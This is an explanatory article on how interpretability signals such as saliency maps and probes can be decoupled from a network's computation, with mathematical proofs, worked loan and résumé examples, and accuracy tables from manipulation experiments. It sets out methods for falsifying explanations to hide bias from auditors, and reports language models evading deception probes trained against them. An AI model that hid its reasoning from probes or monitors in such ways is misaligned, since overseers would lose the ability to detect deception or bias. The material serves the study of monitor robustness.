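# The cost of decoupling a model's internal signals from its computation

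## What does it mean for a signal to come apart from the computation, and how is the cost counted?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A modern network may contain billions of numbers, and nobody can tell its reasons just by looking at them. Researchers therefore rely on signals, which are things they can compute from the model and take as evidence of what drives its output. A heat map over a chest X-ray is a signal if a doctor takes the bright area as the reason for the model's diagnosis. The output of a small detector that a company runs on a chatbot's internal state to catch deception is also a signal.

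A signal is faithful when it correctly shows what the prediction depends on, but it can stop being faithful. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained existing photograph classifiers a little further. The heat maps used to explain the networks' predictions moved to irrelevant parts of the image, while the networks still classified almost as well as before. Decoupling is a change in a signal without a matching change in what drives the predictions, and its cost is whatever the model loses as a result.

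How much decoupling hurts a model's performance matters to anyone who relies on its internal signals. If decoupling ruined performance, a model that scored well on tests would probably still have signals that reflect its computation. A good score is no evidence of this if decoupling barely affects performance.

### Networks, losses and the four signals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image or a text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with some of the parameters, applies a simple nonlinear operation and outputs a new list. The last layer gives each possible answer a score, and a classifier predicts the answer with the highest score.

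Training sets a network's parameters by reducing the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. It works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over many examples. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if two internal features reduce the loss equally well, training does not favor either one. Many parameter settings reach the same loss, and the resulting networks can depend on different features.

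Most of the experiments on decoupling concern one of four signals.

A **saliency map** gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the prediction. In the simplest kind, pixel j gets the value ∂s/∂xⱼ, where s(x) is the network's score for a class. This slope is how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. It describes tiny changes around one image, not the effect of removing the pixel. Other methods compute the scores differently, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

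An **attention weight** comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position t, an attention head computes a weighted sum over the tokens:

output at t = Σᵤ aₜᵤ vᵤ, where aₜᵤ = exp(qₜ·kᵤ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

Here q, k and v are vectors that the head computes from the tokens, and d is the number of entries in q and in k. The weights aₜᵤ are positive and add up to one. Each weight is the share with which vᵤ enters the sum, but the weight alone doesn't show how important vᵤ is, because that also depends on what vᵤ contains and what later layers do with the result.

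An **activation** is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. People can draw false conclusions from an activation, such as that a certain direction in the vector space will always represent gender, but the activation itself cannot be false because it is an intermediate result of the computation.

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe, the common form, computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the probe's parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how researchers train a probe. They give it activations from inputs with known labels, compare its predictions with those labels, and use the error to update the probe, leaving the network under study unchanged. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that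 it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

A high probe score means that the property, or at least something correlated with it, can be read from the activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that actually picks up on how common a word is. They also warn that a very flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

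### Encoding is not reliance

Suppose a company uses a model to screen résumés. The model encodes an applicant's gender if a probe can read it from the activations. It relies on gender if changing the gender would change the applicant's score. Fel and colleagues use this example to distinguish the two, since the model may represent gender but should not base its decision on it.

A toy version makes the gap plain. Let the activation consist of two numbers, one for experience and one for gender (+1 or −1), and let the screener compute

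score = 2 × experience + 0 × gender.

A probe on the second number identifies gender every time, yet flipping that number doesn't change the score. If the number's weight is changed from 0 to 0.5, the screener becomes discriminatory, but the probe performs exactly as before because it uses only the activation, not the weights after it. In general, if the score is w·h + b and gender lies along a direction v, the score depends on that direction only when w·v is not zero. Real networks have further nonlinear layers after the activation, so no single product is enough to determine whether the output depends on v.

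Trained networks encode some information that is of no use to their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of the networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy for that type of network fell to about 61%, which is still above chance. These were small recurrent networks, but the distinction between what a network encodes and what it uses has held up for large language models, and *What do your logits know?*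 (2026) treats it as well established.

Whether a model relies on information it encodes can depend on the circumstances. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real résumés under instructions not to discriminate. The models showed minimal bias in a simple test, but when the prompts included details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Karvonen and Marks then found the directions for race and gender in the activations of several open models and moved every activation to a neutral midpoint along them. The differences typically fell below 1%. Because the decisions changed when the encoded information did, this is evidence that the models relied on it, which a probe score could not have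 provided.

A clean result on one behavioral test therefore rules out little. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that a user's stated demographic group shifted how strongly models represented that user as an expert, even where the reading level of the answers hardly varied. Pushing activations along this "expertise" direction raised one small model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 24.8%. This shows that the representation can change decisions, but not how often it does so without intervention.

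### The usual training objective

Most experiments on decoupling use some form of one recipe. The researcher adds a term for the signal to the loss and trains the network to minimize

task loss + λ × signal loss.

The task loss is low when the predictions are right, and the signal loss is low when the signal looks the way the researcher wants. In one experiment by Heo and colleagues, the signal loss was the average squared difference between the saliency map and a fixed picture that was bright only in an arbitrary region, such as the border of the image. Because the map is a function of the model's parameters, training can change it by adjusting them, just as it changes a prediction.

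λ sets the weight of the signal term relative to the task term. At λ = 0, the signal has no influence on training. As λ grows, training can reduce task performance more for the same improvement in the signal. A finite λ does not guarantee that the signal reaches its target. Values of λ from different studies are not comparable because the losses are in different units. It makes more sense to compare how much task performance each model lost and how much its signal changed.

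Recent work on language models often uses the same structure with the terms arranged differently. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) minimizes a probe loss plus β times a penalty for drifting away from the original model's outputs on harmless requests. A larger β therefore protects the original behavior rather than putting more pressure on the signal.

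### What to count

The most obvious cost is lost accuracy, the percentage of test inputs the model gets right before the manipulation minus the percentage afterward. The choice of baseline matters somewhat, because extra training can shift accuracy by itself. Heo and colleagues use the original pretrained networks as the baseline. A stricter comparison would train a second copy of each network for the same number of steps with λ = 0.

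The **share of predictions changed** is counted separately from accuracy because many predictions can change while accuracy stays the same. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they make mistakes on different ones. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average, as a hiring audit shows. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, favored the white names by 2.12 percentage points overall, but the name changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs, 953 times in favor of the white name and 443 times in favor of the Black one. (GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap.) A decoupling study that reports only the accuracy before and after could miss changes that cancel out in the same way.

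**Added parameters** are the cost when a developer leaves the original network alone and attaches extra neurons or layers that affect only the signal. Accuracy may not change, but the model gets bigger, and an auditor with access to its parameters could find the additions.

Accuracy on one task is too narrow a measure for a language model, so researchers also measure the loss of **general ability**. Libon and colleagues average three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check were followed). They compare this average with the original model's and choose versions for closer analysis from those that keep at least 95% of it. The average can hide a loss on one benchmark. In their comparison runs with DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, one model fell from 56%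 to 53% on MMLU and from 39% to 36% on GSM8K, but gained a point on IFEval. Its average works out to about 96% of the original, which is above the 95% threshold, even though it lost about 8% of its GSM8K score.

### Did the computation change too?

A low cost is evidence that decoupling is easy only if the signal has actually been decoupled from the computation. Suppose a developer penalizes the résumé screener whenever its saliency map marks words that reveal gender, and the marks disappear. The screener may still rely on those words without the map showing it, which would be decoupling. Or it may have stopped relying on them, in which case the map is faithful and the developer has fixed a real fault.

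Both outcomes occur in practice. Fel and colleagues used the recipe to repair a model. They trained an image network to tell landbirds from waterbirds on photographs where every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the network could get the right answer from the background alone. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. When they added a penalty on how strongly the output responded to the background direction in the activations, that accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. The test images showed each bird on both backgrounds, so the gain reflects a change in what the network relied on.

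To tell the two outcomes apart, researchers remove an input, swap it for another, or ablate a component (delete or neutralize part of the network), and check whether the output changes. Heo and colleagues tested a manipulated network by disturbing regions of 10,000 images in the order of importance given by the original saliency maps. Its scores fell along almost the same curve as the original network's. When they followed the new maps instead, the scores fell less than when they disturbed regions at random. So the network still depended on the regions marked by the original maps, and the new maps were wrong. They report this check for one architecture and one type of manipulation, so it supports their other results only indirectly.

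If an intervention deletes a piece of information and nothing changes, the network may not have relied on that information, or it may hold a second copy. Barez and colleagues therefore point out that unchanged performance after erasing a probe's direction does not establish that the information was unused.

### Two questions

A developer who wants a misleading signal can sometimes obtain one. Heo and colleagues imagine a "lazy developer" who discovers that a model for predicting income is biased and, instead of repairing it, trains it so that the explanation shown to a regulator looks unbiased. They built such a classifier, and its explanation hid the importance it gave to race and sex. Such a developer can choose any signal loss, try many values of λ and discard the failures, and one success is enough to show that a misleading signal is possible.

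Ordinary training might produce a misleading signal when the signal is part of the objective, even if the developer is honest. For example, a company might add a probe for deception to the loss because it wants a less deceptive model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) describe the concern that the model learns to evade detection and keeps the unwanted behavior. The lazy developer's success proves that parameters with a misleading signal exist, but it doesn't show whether training reaches them when nobody is aiming for them.

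People who expect this often cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about targets in monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By this reasoning, a probe's score tracks deception in models trained without the probe, but once the score is part of the loss, optimization favors any change that lowers it. Some of those changes reduce deception, while others only shift the activations to where the probe no longer responds, and the loss falls either way. This can happen without the model wanting to hide anything, which is why Fel and colleagues call it "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation".

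However, the law is an adage, and it can't be used to predict how much a given measure can be optimized before it becomes unreliable. Libon and colleagues found that models quickly evaded a probe held fixed during training, as the law would suggest, but that the models' behavior improved when the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed.

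## Why can an explanation change while every prediction stays the same?

Heo and colleagues showed experimentally that a saliency map can change while a network's predictions barely do. A year later, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explained this mathematically by proving that for any classifier, there is another with exactly the same outputs on all real data but with a saliency map that the developer can choose almost entirely.

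The proof relies on the fact that real inputs take up very little of the space of possible inputs. A grayscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with D = 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. Handwritten digits differ in far fewer ways, such as the slant or the thickness of the stroke. If d numbers are enough to describe those differences, the digits lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the D-dimensional space, as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. Researchers call this surface the data manifold.

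Training compares a classifier's outputs with the right answers only at real inputs. This determines how the score changes along the surface, from one real image to a similar one. It does little to determine how the score changes off the surface, where there are no training examples. But a gradient contains slopes in all D directions, and D − d of them lead off the surface. A developer can change those slopes without changing the score of any real input.

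### A loan model that hides its use of gender

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank that discriminates against women. Its model takes three numbers: gender (1 for men, −1 for women), income (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and taxes paid. The model computes

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 0 × taxes

and a standard function then turns the score into a probability. Suppose the bank lends when the score is positive. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, (0.9, 0.1, 0), so a regulator who sees it knows immediately that gender dominates.

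In this example everyone pays 40% tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes = 0 for every real applicant. That equation describes a flat two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional input space, and the direction (0, 0.4, −1) is perpendicular to it. The bank now adds 1000 times the left side of the equation to the score:

new score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × taxes

A woman with an income of 0.5 pays 0.2 in taxes. Her old score is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85. Her new score is −0.9 + 200.05 − 200, which is also −0.85. A man with the same income scores 0.95 under both formulas. The bank still rejects her and accepts him, but the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000). If the regulator scales the entries so that their absolute values add up to one, gender's share falls from 90% to 0.06%.

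The new gradient is a correct description of the new formula. Raising someone's income by 0.01 without raising their taxes would add about 4 points to the score. However, no such applicant exists, and for real applicants the two huge terms cancel. The gradient is no longer faithful because it mostly describes applicants who can't exist. Changing only an applicant's gender still moves the score by 1.8, as before.

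The trick leaves every prediction unchanged only if the tax equation holds exactly. If a clerk records the woman's taxes as 0.199 instead of 0.2, her new score becomes +0.15 and she gets the loan. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 1000, the same mistake would move her score by only 0.01, but gender would keep 6% of the gradient. A larger multiplier hides more of gender's influence but makes the model more sensitive to small errors in the data. Anders and colleagues didn't face this problem because they generated their applicants artificially. They had first used two real credit datasets, but the licenses didn't allow them to publish the results.

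### From a flat surface to a curved one

The same trick works for any linear score w·x + c when the data satisfy an equation n·x = b. The developer can add λ(n·x − b) to the score for any number λ, which changes the gradient from w to w + λn. Each further independent equation gives the developer another direction in which to change the gradient.

Neural networks aren't linear, and the surface on which images lie is probably curved, but the theorem still applies. Let f be the classifier's score on the surface, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the slopes the developer wants in the D − d perpendicular directions. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole input space that equals f on the surface and has exactly those slopes there.

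The proof builds F in small patches. Within a patch, one can bend the coordinates so that the surface becomes flat. The first d coordinates then give a position on the surface, and the others, y₁, y₂ and so on, are zero everywhere on it. In that patch, define

F = f(position on the surface) + v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + …

On the surface every y is zero, so F equals f. A small step off the surface in the first perpendicular direction changes F at the rate v₁, as the developer wanted. The proof joins the patches by averaging them with smooth weights that add up to one everywhere. Each patch equals f on the surface, so the average does too. The weights change from place to place, but their slopes cancel because their sum is constant. Anders and colleagues could not find this result in the literature but suspected that geometers would find it obvious.

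The developer controls D − d slopes, but the d slopes along the surface stay as they were. To bound the resulting error, Anders and colleagues rescale the maps so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves the relative importance of the entries unchanged. A slope along the surface can then miss its target by at most 1, and the other slopes hit theirs exactly. So

mean squared error ≤ (d × 1² + (D − d) × 0²) / D = d/D

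With d = 20 and D = 784, this is 20/784, or about 0.026, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.16 per entry on a scale of width one. The entries in the proof are slopes in coordinates aligned with the surface, rather than in single pixels. The theorem applies to the plain gradient, to the gradient multiplied by the input, and to one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs.

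A small bound on the error doesn't guarantee a recognizable picture. Suppose the target map is 0.5 on 5% of the pixels and zero elsewhere. A blank map would have a mean squared error of 0.0125, well within the bound of 0.026. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a chosen picture appears.

### The experiments

Anders and colleagues used three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and CIFAR10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They trained a classifier on each, made a copy, and trained the copy further to minimize

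(difference from the original outputs)² + γ × (difference from the target map)²

with γ = 4. This is the usual recipe of a task term and a signal term, except that the task term ties the copy to the original network instead of to the correct labels. The target map was a picture of the number 42. The copies had the same architecture as the originals, so the manipulation added no parameters.

It worked on test images as well as training images. The structural similarity between the new maps and the target, a measure of visual likeness that equals 1 for identical pictures, was about 0.8. Anders and colleagues summarize the cost as a change of about 0.2 percent in accuracy and an output error of order 0.001. Their detailed results differ quite a bit between datasets:

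| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Mean squared error of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.006–0.009 |

The ranges cover the three explanation methods in the theorem, with a slightly different version of LRP, and a fourth method, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

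On CIFAR10 the networks lost 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, noticeably more than the summary figure. The test set has 10,000 images, so the largest loss means that the predicted class changed for at least 94 of them. The claim that every prediction stays the same is therefore true of the function in the theorem but only approximately true of these networks.

The experiments also support the geometric explanation. When Anders and colleagues kept only the part of each map that lies along the data surface, the original and manipulated networks had similar maps again.

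### Are real data low-dimensional?

The bound d/D is only useful if d is small. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbors. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbors on a line, four times as many on a sheet, and 2ᵈ times as many on a d-dimensional surface. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image. Even with the highest estimates, d/D is about 0.017 for MNIST and 0.0003 for ImageNet. As a check, they applied the method to artificial dog pictures that varied in at most 10 ways and got about 10.

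These estimates are less reliable than they look. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports results from eight estimators on images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that two of the most common estimators, including the one Pope and colleagues used, increasingly underestimate the true dimension as it grows. They add that researchers still debate whether real data lie on such surfaces.

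For MNIST, at least, some evidence doesn't depend on counting neighbors. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes several studies in which networks compressed each digit to between 5 and 10 numbers and still reconstructed it well. The argument also holds if the estimate of d is far off. If d were 85 for MNIST, d/D would still be only 0.11.

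It matters more that real images lie near a surface, not exactly on it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that a flat surface needs 153 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in MNIST, leaving the other 5% off it. A curved surface can fit more closely with fewer dimensions, but probably not perfectly. Steep slopes off the surface then affect real predictions, just as the misrecorded tax did, which may be one reason the manipulated networks lost some accuracy.

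Images may also lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, as *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found. The theorem still holds in that case, because its proof works patch by patch.

If an auditor has only a fixed set of test inputs, the data doesn't need to be low-dimensional for explanations to change while predictions stay the same. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) studied ReLU networks, whose nonlinear operation replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of outputs and gradients at those inputs, some ReLU network has those outputs and gradients. The data surface matters for the stronger claim that the two classifiers also agree on real inputs nobody has tested yet.

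Language models are an extreme case. A model's vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that represent its input tokens are isolated points. Schulte and Rügamer note that a finite set of points has dimension zero. A small step from any of these points, in any direction, therefore leaves the data.

However, Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that if a function's values are fixed throughout a full region of the input space, its gradient there is fixed too. So if real data filled the space, a developer could not change the gradient of a classifier's output without changing the output.

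### A loophole that does not depend on the data

A developer could change many saliency maps without changing any prediction, because people usually compute these maps from the class scores before the network turns those scores into probabilities. The softmax function, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), does this conversion, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change its output. For example, scores of (2, 1) and (7, 6) both give probabilities of 73% and 27%.

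Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the added number can be any function of the input. If a developer adds g(x) to all the scores, the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, but no probability changes on any input, including static. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports that such a change altered the heat maps that Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method, produced for a network meant to locate a soccer ball.

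This manipulation doesn't reduce accuracy, but it is easy to defeat. The heat maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same, so an auditor can use those instead. Those heat maps don't help against the bank's trick, because the bank's new formula also changes the slope of the probability.

### Can a real network represent the altered function?

Anders and colleagues proved that a suitable function exists, but a developer needs a network that computes it. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any smooth function and its gradient as closely as one likes.

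"Enough" can be a very large number. Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen (2019), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks*, studied networks that can approximate every function with n bounded derivatives, along with its slopes, to within an error ε. They proved that with D inputs, such a network needs at least on the order of

ε^(−D / (2(n − 1)))

weights. For n = 2 and D = 784, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 2³⁹², far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

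Manipulation can still be possible in practice. The formula is for an architecture flexible enough to represent every function of this kind over the whole input space, but a developer needs only one function, and it only has to be right near the data. The networks of Anders and colleagues evidently had enough capacity for this. The mathematics doesn't provide a useful estimate of how much accuracy a network of a given size must give up.

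Internal signals may be easier to manipulate in larger networks. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports an attack on 16 versions of an image classifier with different depths and widths. The attack targeted another kind of signal, artificial images meant to show what a neuron responds to, and tended to work better on networks with more parameters. The same manipulation may therefore degrade a small network more, but the evidence is a correlation in one family of models.

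### Does training find it?

Anders and colleagues put the target map in the loss, and gradient descent found manipulated networks on all three datasets. This doesn't show what ordinary training does with the free slopes.

Melamed and colleagues worked this out for networks with one hidden layer and data on a flat surface through the origin. Each training step changes a hidden neuron's weights by some combination of the training inputs. All of those inputs lie on the surface, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes. It keeps the random values it had before training. They proved that the gradient's length in the perpendicular directions is then, with high probability, at least

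√(kℓ / (2mD))

where k of the network's m hidden neurons are active and ℓ is the number of perpendicular directions. If half the neurons are active, D = 784 and ℓ = 764, this is about 0.49. More training data from the same surface would not reduce it.

Smaller initial weights reduce the off-surface slopes. L2 regularization, a common penalty on large weights, also pushes them toward zero, so training does not leave them completely undetermined. With this penalty, a developer needs a stronger manipulation to make the explanation show a picture of the number 42. Anders and colleagues trained their original CIFAR10 network with such a penalty and could still manipulate it afterward.

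Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of an ordinary gradient lies along the data in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They generated a version of MNIST that lies on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space. On average, the part of the gradient along the surface was 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. In terms of squared length, only about a tenth of the gradient lay along the surface, and the rest was perpendicular to it. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered to fool it, raised the ratio of lengths from 0.31 to 0.68.

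An ordinary saliency map can therefore consist largely of slopes that have little to do with real images, even when the developer is honest. These slopes look like noise, though, which is less likely to mislead someone than a clean map pointing to the wrong features. Bordt and colleagues proved that even a classifier that gets every test input right can have a gradient that points entirely off the surface for almost half of them.

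### Signals that are not gradients

The theorem is about slopes at real inputs, but LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, change parts of an input and measure how the model's output responds. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a similar weakness in these methods. The changed inputs often don't resemble real data, so a model can be biased on real people and appear unbiased in the explanation. In the loan example, an applicant whose income has changed but whose taxes haven't is obviously fake, so the bank could check whether taxes equal 0.4 × income and use a fair formula whenever they don't. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduced this kind of attack with altered models that made similar predictions to the original and still used the protected attribute.

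A probe reads activations on real inputs, so changing how the model behaves away from the data doesn't affect it. But activations can change in another way while the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model computes its output scores as Wh, where h is the last layer's activation and W is a matrix of weights. A developer can replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, and the scores will be the same on every input. A probe trained on the old activations may then fail completely, but a linear probe trained on the new ones can read everything the old one could.

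Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, considered two models that always produce the same scores and have last-layer activations of the same size. They proved that, under certain conditions, the two models' last-layer activations can differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the scores include constant terms. The developer can then rearrange the information in that layer but cannot remove it without changing the scores.

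One condition is that the scores depend on every direction of the activation. A language model with tens of thousands of output tokens can meet this condition, but a résumé screener that outputs a single score cannot meet it if its activation has more than one entry. If that score does not depend on the entry for gender, the developer can scramble or delete the entry without changing the score. The result also covers only the last layer, while researchers often train probes on earlier ones.

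## How much accuracy does it cost to falsify a saliency map?

In the main experiments, falsifying a saliency map or a similar explanation reduced accuracy by zero to about six percentage points. Retraining an existing network usually reduced it by one to three points. Attaching new parts to a network often barely reduced accuracy but made the network larger. In some experiments, accuracy fell only slightly but a large share of individual predictions changed.

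### Retraining image classifiers

Heo and colleagues started with VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained each one further on the usual sum of a task loss and λ times a signal loss, making separate versions to falsify Grad-CAM maps and LRP maps. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs hundreds of small grids, called feature maps, which show where certain patterns appear in the image. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how steeply the class score rises with it, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Heo and colleagues computed the LRP maps at a similarly late layer.

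Three of their penalties produce maps that are merely uninformative, which they call passive fooling. The location penalty pulls the map toward a picture that is bright only along the border. The top-k penalty adds up the new map's values, ignoring signs, over the pixels that were in the top k% of the original map, so training darkens whatever used to be bright. The center-mass penalty rewards distance between the new map's center of mass and the old one's. In one dimension, the center of mass is

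C = Σⱼ j × hⱼ / Σⱼ hⱼ

where hⱼ is the map's value at position j.

Active fooling makes the map point to the wrong object. Heo and colleagues built 1,300 composite images that each contained both African elephants and firetrucks, and kept 200 for testing. The penalty was the squared difference between the new elephant map and the old firetruck map, plus the same difference with the two classes exchanged. They still computed the task loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which they consider essential for maintaining accuracy.

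They counted a map as falsified if its score met a cutoff, which they chose by eye after comparing maps from different stages of training. For the location penalty, the average squared difference from the border picture had to be at most 0.2. The border covers 49% of that picture, so a uniform gray map can score as low as 0.25. A map that meets the cutoff must therefore be brighter at the border than in the middle, but it may not look much like a frame. For the center-mass penalty, the center had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. For the swap, the new map's rank correlation with the old map for the other class had to exceed its rank correlation with the old map for its own class by at least 0.5.

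The table gives the results for the networks retrained to falsify Grad-CAM. Each cell shows accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, followed by the success rate. The swap has two success rates, one for the elephant maps and one for the firetruck maps.

| Penalty | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Location | 71.5%; 89.2% | 74.2%; 97.3% | 73.7%; 81.8% |
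| Top-k | 72.1%; 96.0% | 74.7%; 99.9% | 73.1%; 98.3% |
| Center-mass | 70.6%; 81.0% | 74.7%; 67.3% | 72.4%; 72.7% |
| Swap | 71.2%; 1.0% and 70.0% | 75.9%; 76.0% and 87.5% | 71.7%; 4.0% and 0.0% |

Retraining ResNet50 to move its LRP maps to the border reduced accuracy the most, from 76.1% to 73.0%. The average drop across all 24 retrained networks was 1.6 percentage points.

Heo and colleagues report accuracy but not the share of predictions changed. A loss of 3.1 points on 50,000 images means at least about 1,500 predictions changed, and probably more. They found that the loss generally did not fall mainly on the two classes the swap targeted, although one version of VGG19 recognized only 39 of 50 firetrucks, down from 47.

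A manipulation can also reduce accuracy and still fail. The swap almost never worked on DenseNet121, even though Heo and colleagues set λ to 15, compared with at most 6 in the other experiments. The two networks from these failed attempts were the least accurate versions of DenseNet121, at 71.7% and 71.9%. Heo and colleagues think their cutoff may have been too strict, because some of the maps visibly shifted. They also suspect that the network's complexity matters, but three architectures are too few to tell.

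Falsifying one kind of map sometimes falsified another. When Heo and colleagues swapped VGG19's LRP maps, its Grad-CAM maps also passed the cutoff for a swap in 96.5% of cases, even though Grad-CAM was not part of the loss. The effect was usually weaker in the other direction. For example, training ResNet50 to move its Grad-CAM maps to the border worked for 97.3% of images, but only 0.8% of its LRP maps moved there. All these methods use gradients, which may explain why falsifying one can falsify another. Heo and colleagues had no explanation for why the effect is stronger in one direction.

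### Had the computation moved?

If the networks had really started to use different parts of the image, their changed maps would be accurate, and these losses would not come from falsifying them. The pixel-removal test described earlier suggests that at least one network, a DenseNet121 retrained with the top-k penalty on Grad-CAM, still used the same parts.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, consider a closely related kind of test unsuitable for manipulated networks, because retraining preserves predictions on natural images, while the test measures responses to images with parts removed or added. A network could indeed behave normally on natural images and strangely on altered ones. But in the experiment by Heo and colleagues, the original and retrained networks responded almost identically to the same altered images, so they probably relied on the same regions.

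Piland and colleagues also retrained four ImageNet networks for one pass through the data, which took about five hours per network on one graphics card. The attack changed the Grad-CAM maps of all four, including ConvNeXt, a more modern architecture.

One experiment compared networks trained to distinguish photographs of live, healthy irises from six other kinds of image, such as printouts and eyes with textured contact lenses. Those also trained to produce saliency maps of the image border reached an average accuracy of 97.7%, and those trained to produce maps matching regions marked by people reached 97.2%. The false target therefore did no more harm to accuracy than the sensible one. But both groups had a penalty on their maps, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost relative to ordinary training.

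### Adding a part that only changes the map

In a retrained network, the same parameters produce both the prediction and the map, so a change that falsifies the map can make the prediction less accurate. A developer can avoid this by adding new parameters for the map.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) falsified Grad-CAM heat maps without any training. The last convolutional layer of their network, VGG-16, outputs 512 feature maps. They added one more, which contained the picture they wanted Grad-CAM to show, and connected it to the next layer with large weights. The new feature map is the same for every photograph, so it adds a constant to each neuron's input. They cancelled this constant by lowering the neuron's bias (a fixed number that it adds to its inputs) by the same amount, which keeps the class scores the same. Changing the bias this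 way doesn't affect the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight feature maps, so the new feature map dominates the heat map.

Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.592% before the change and 71.594% afterward, a difference of one image in 50,000 that Viering and colleagues attribute to rounding.

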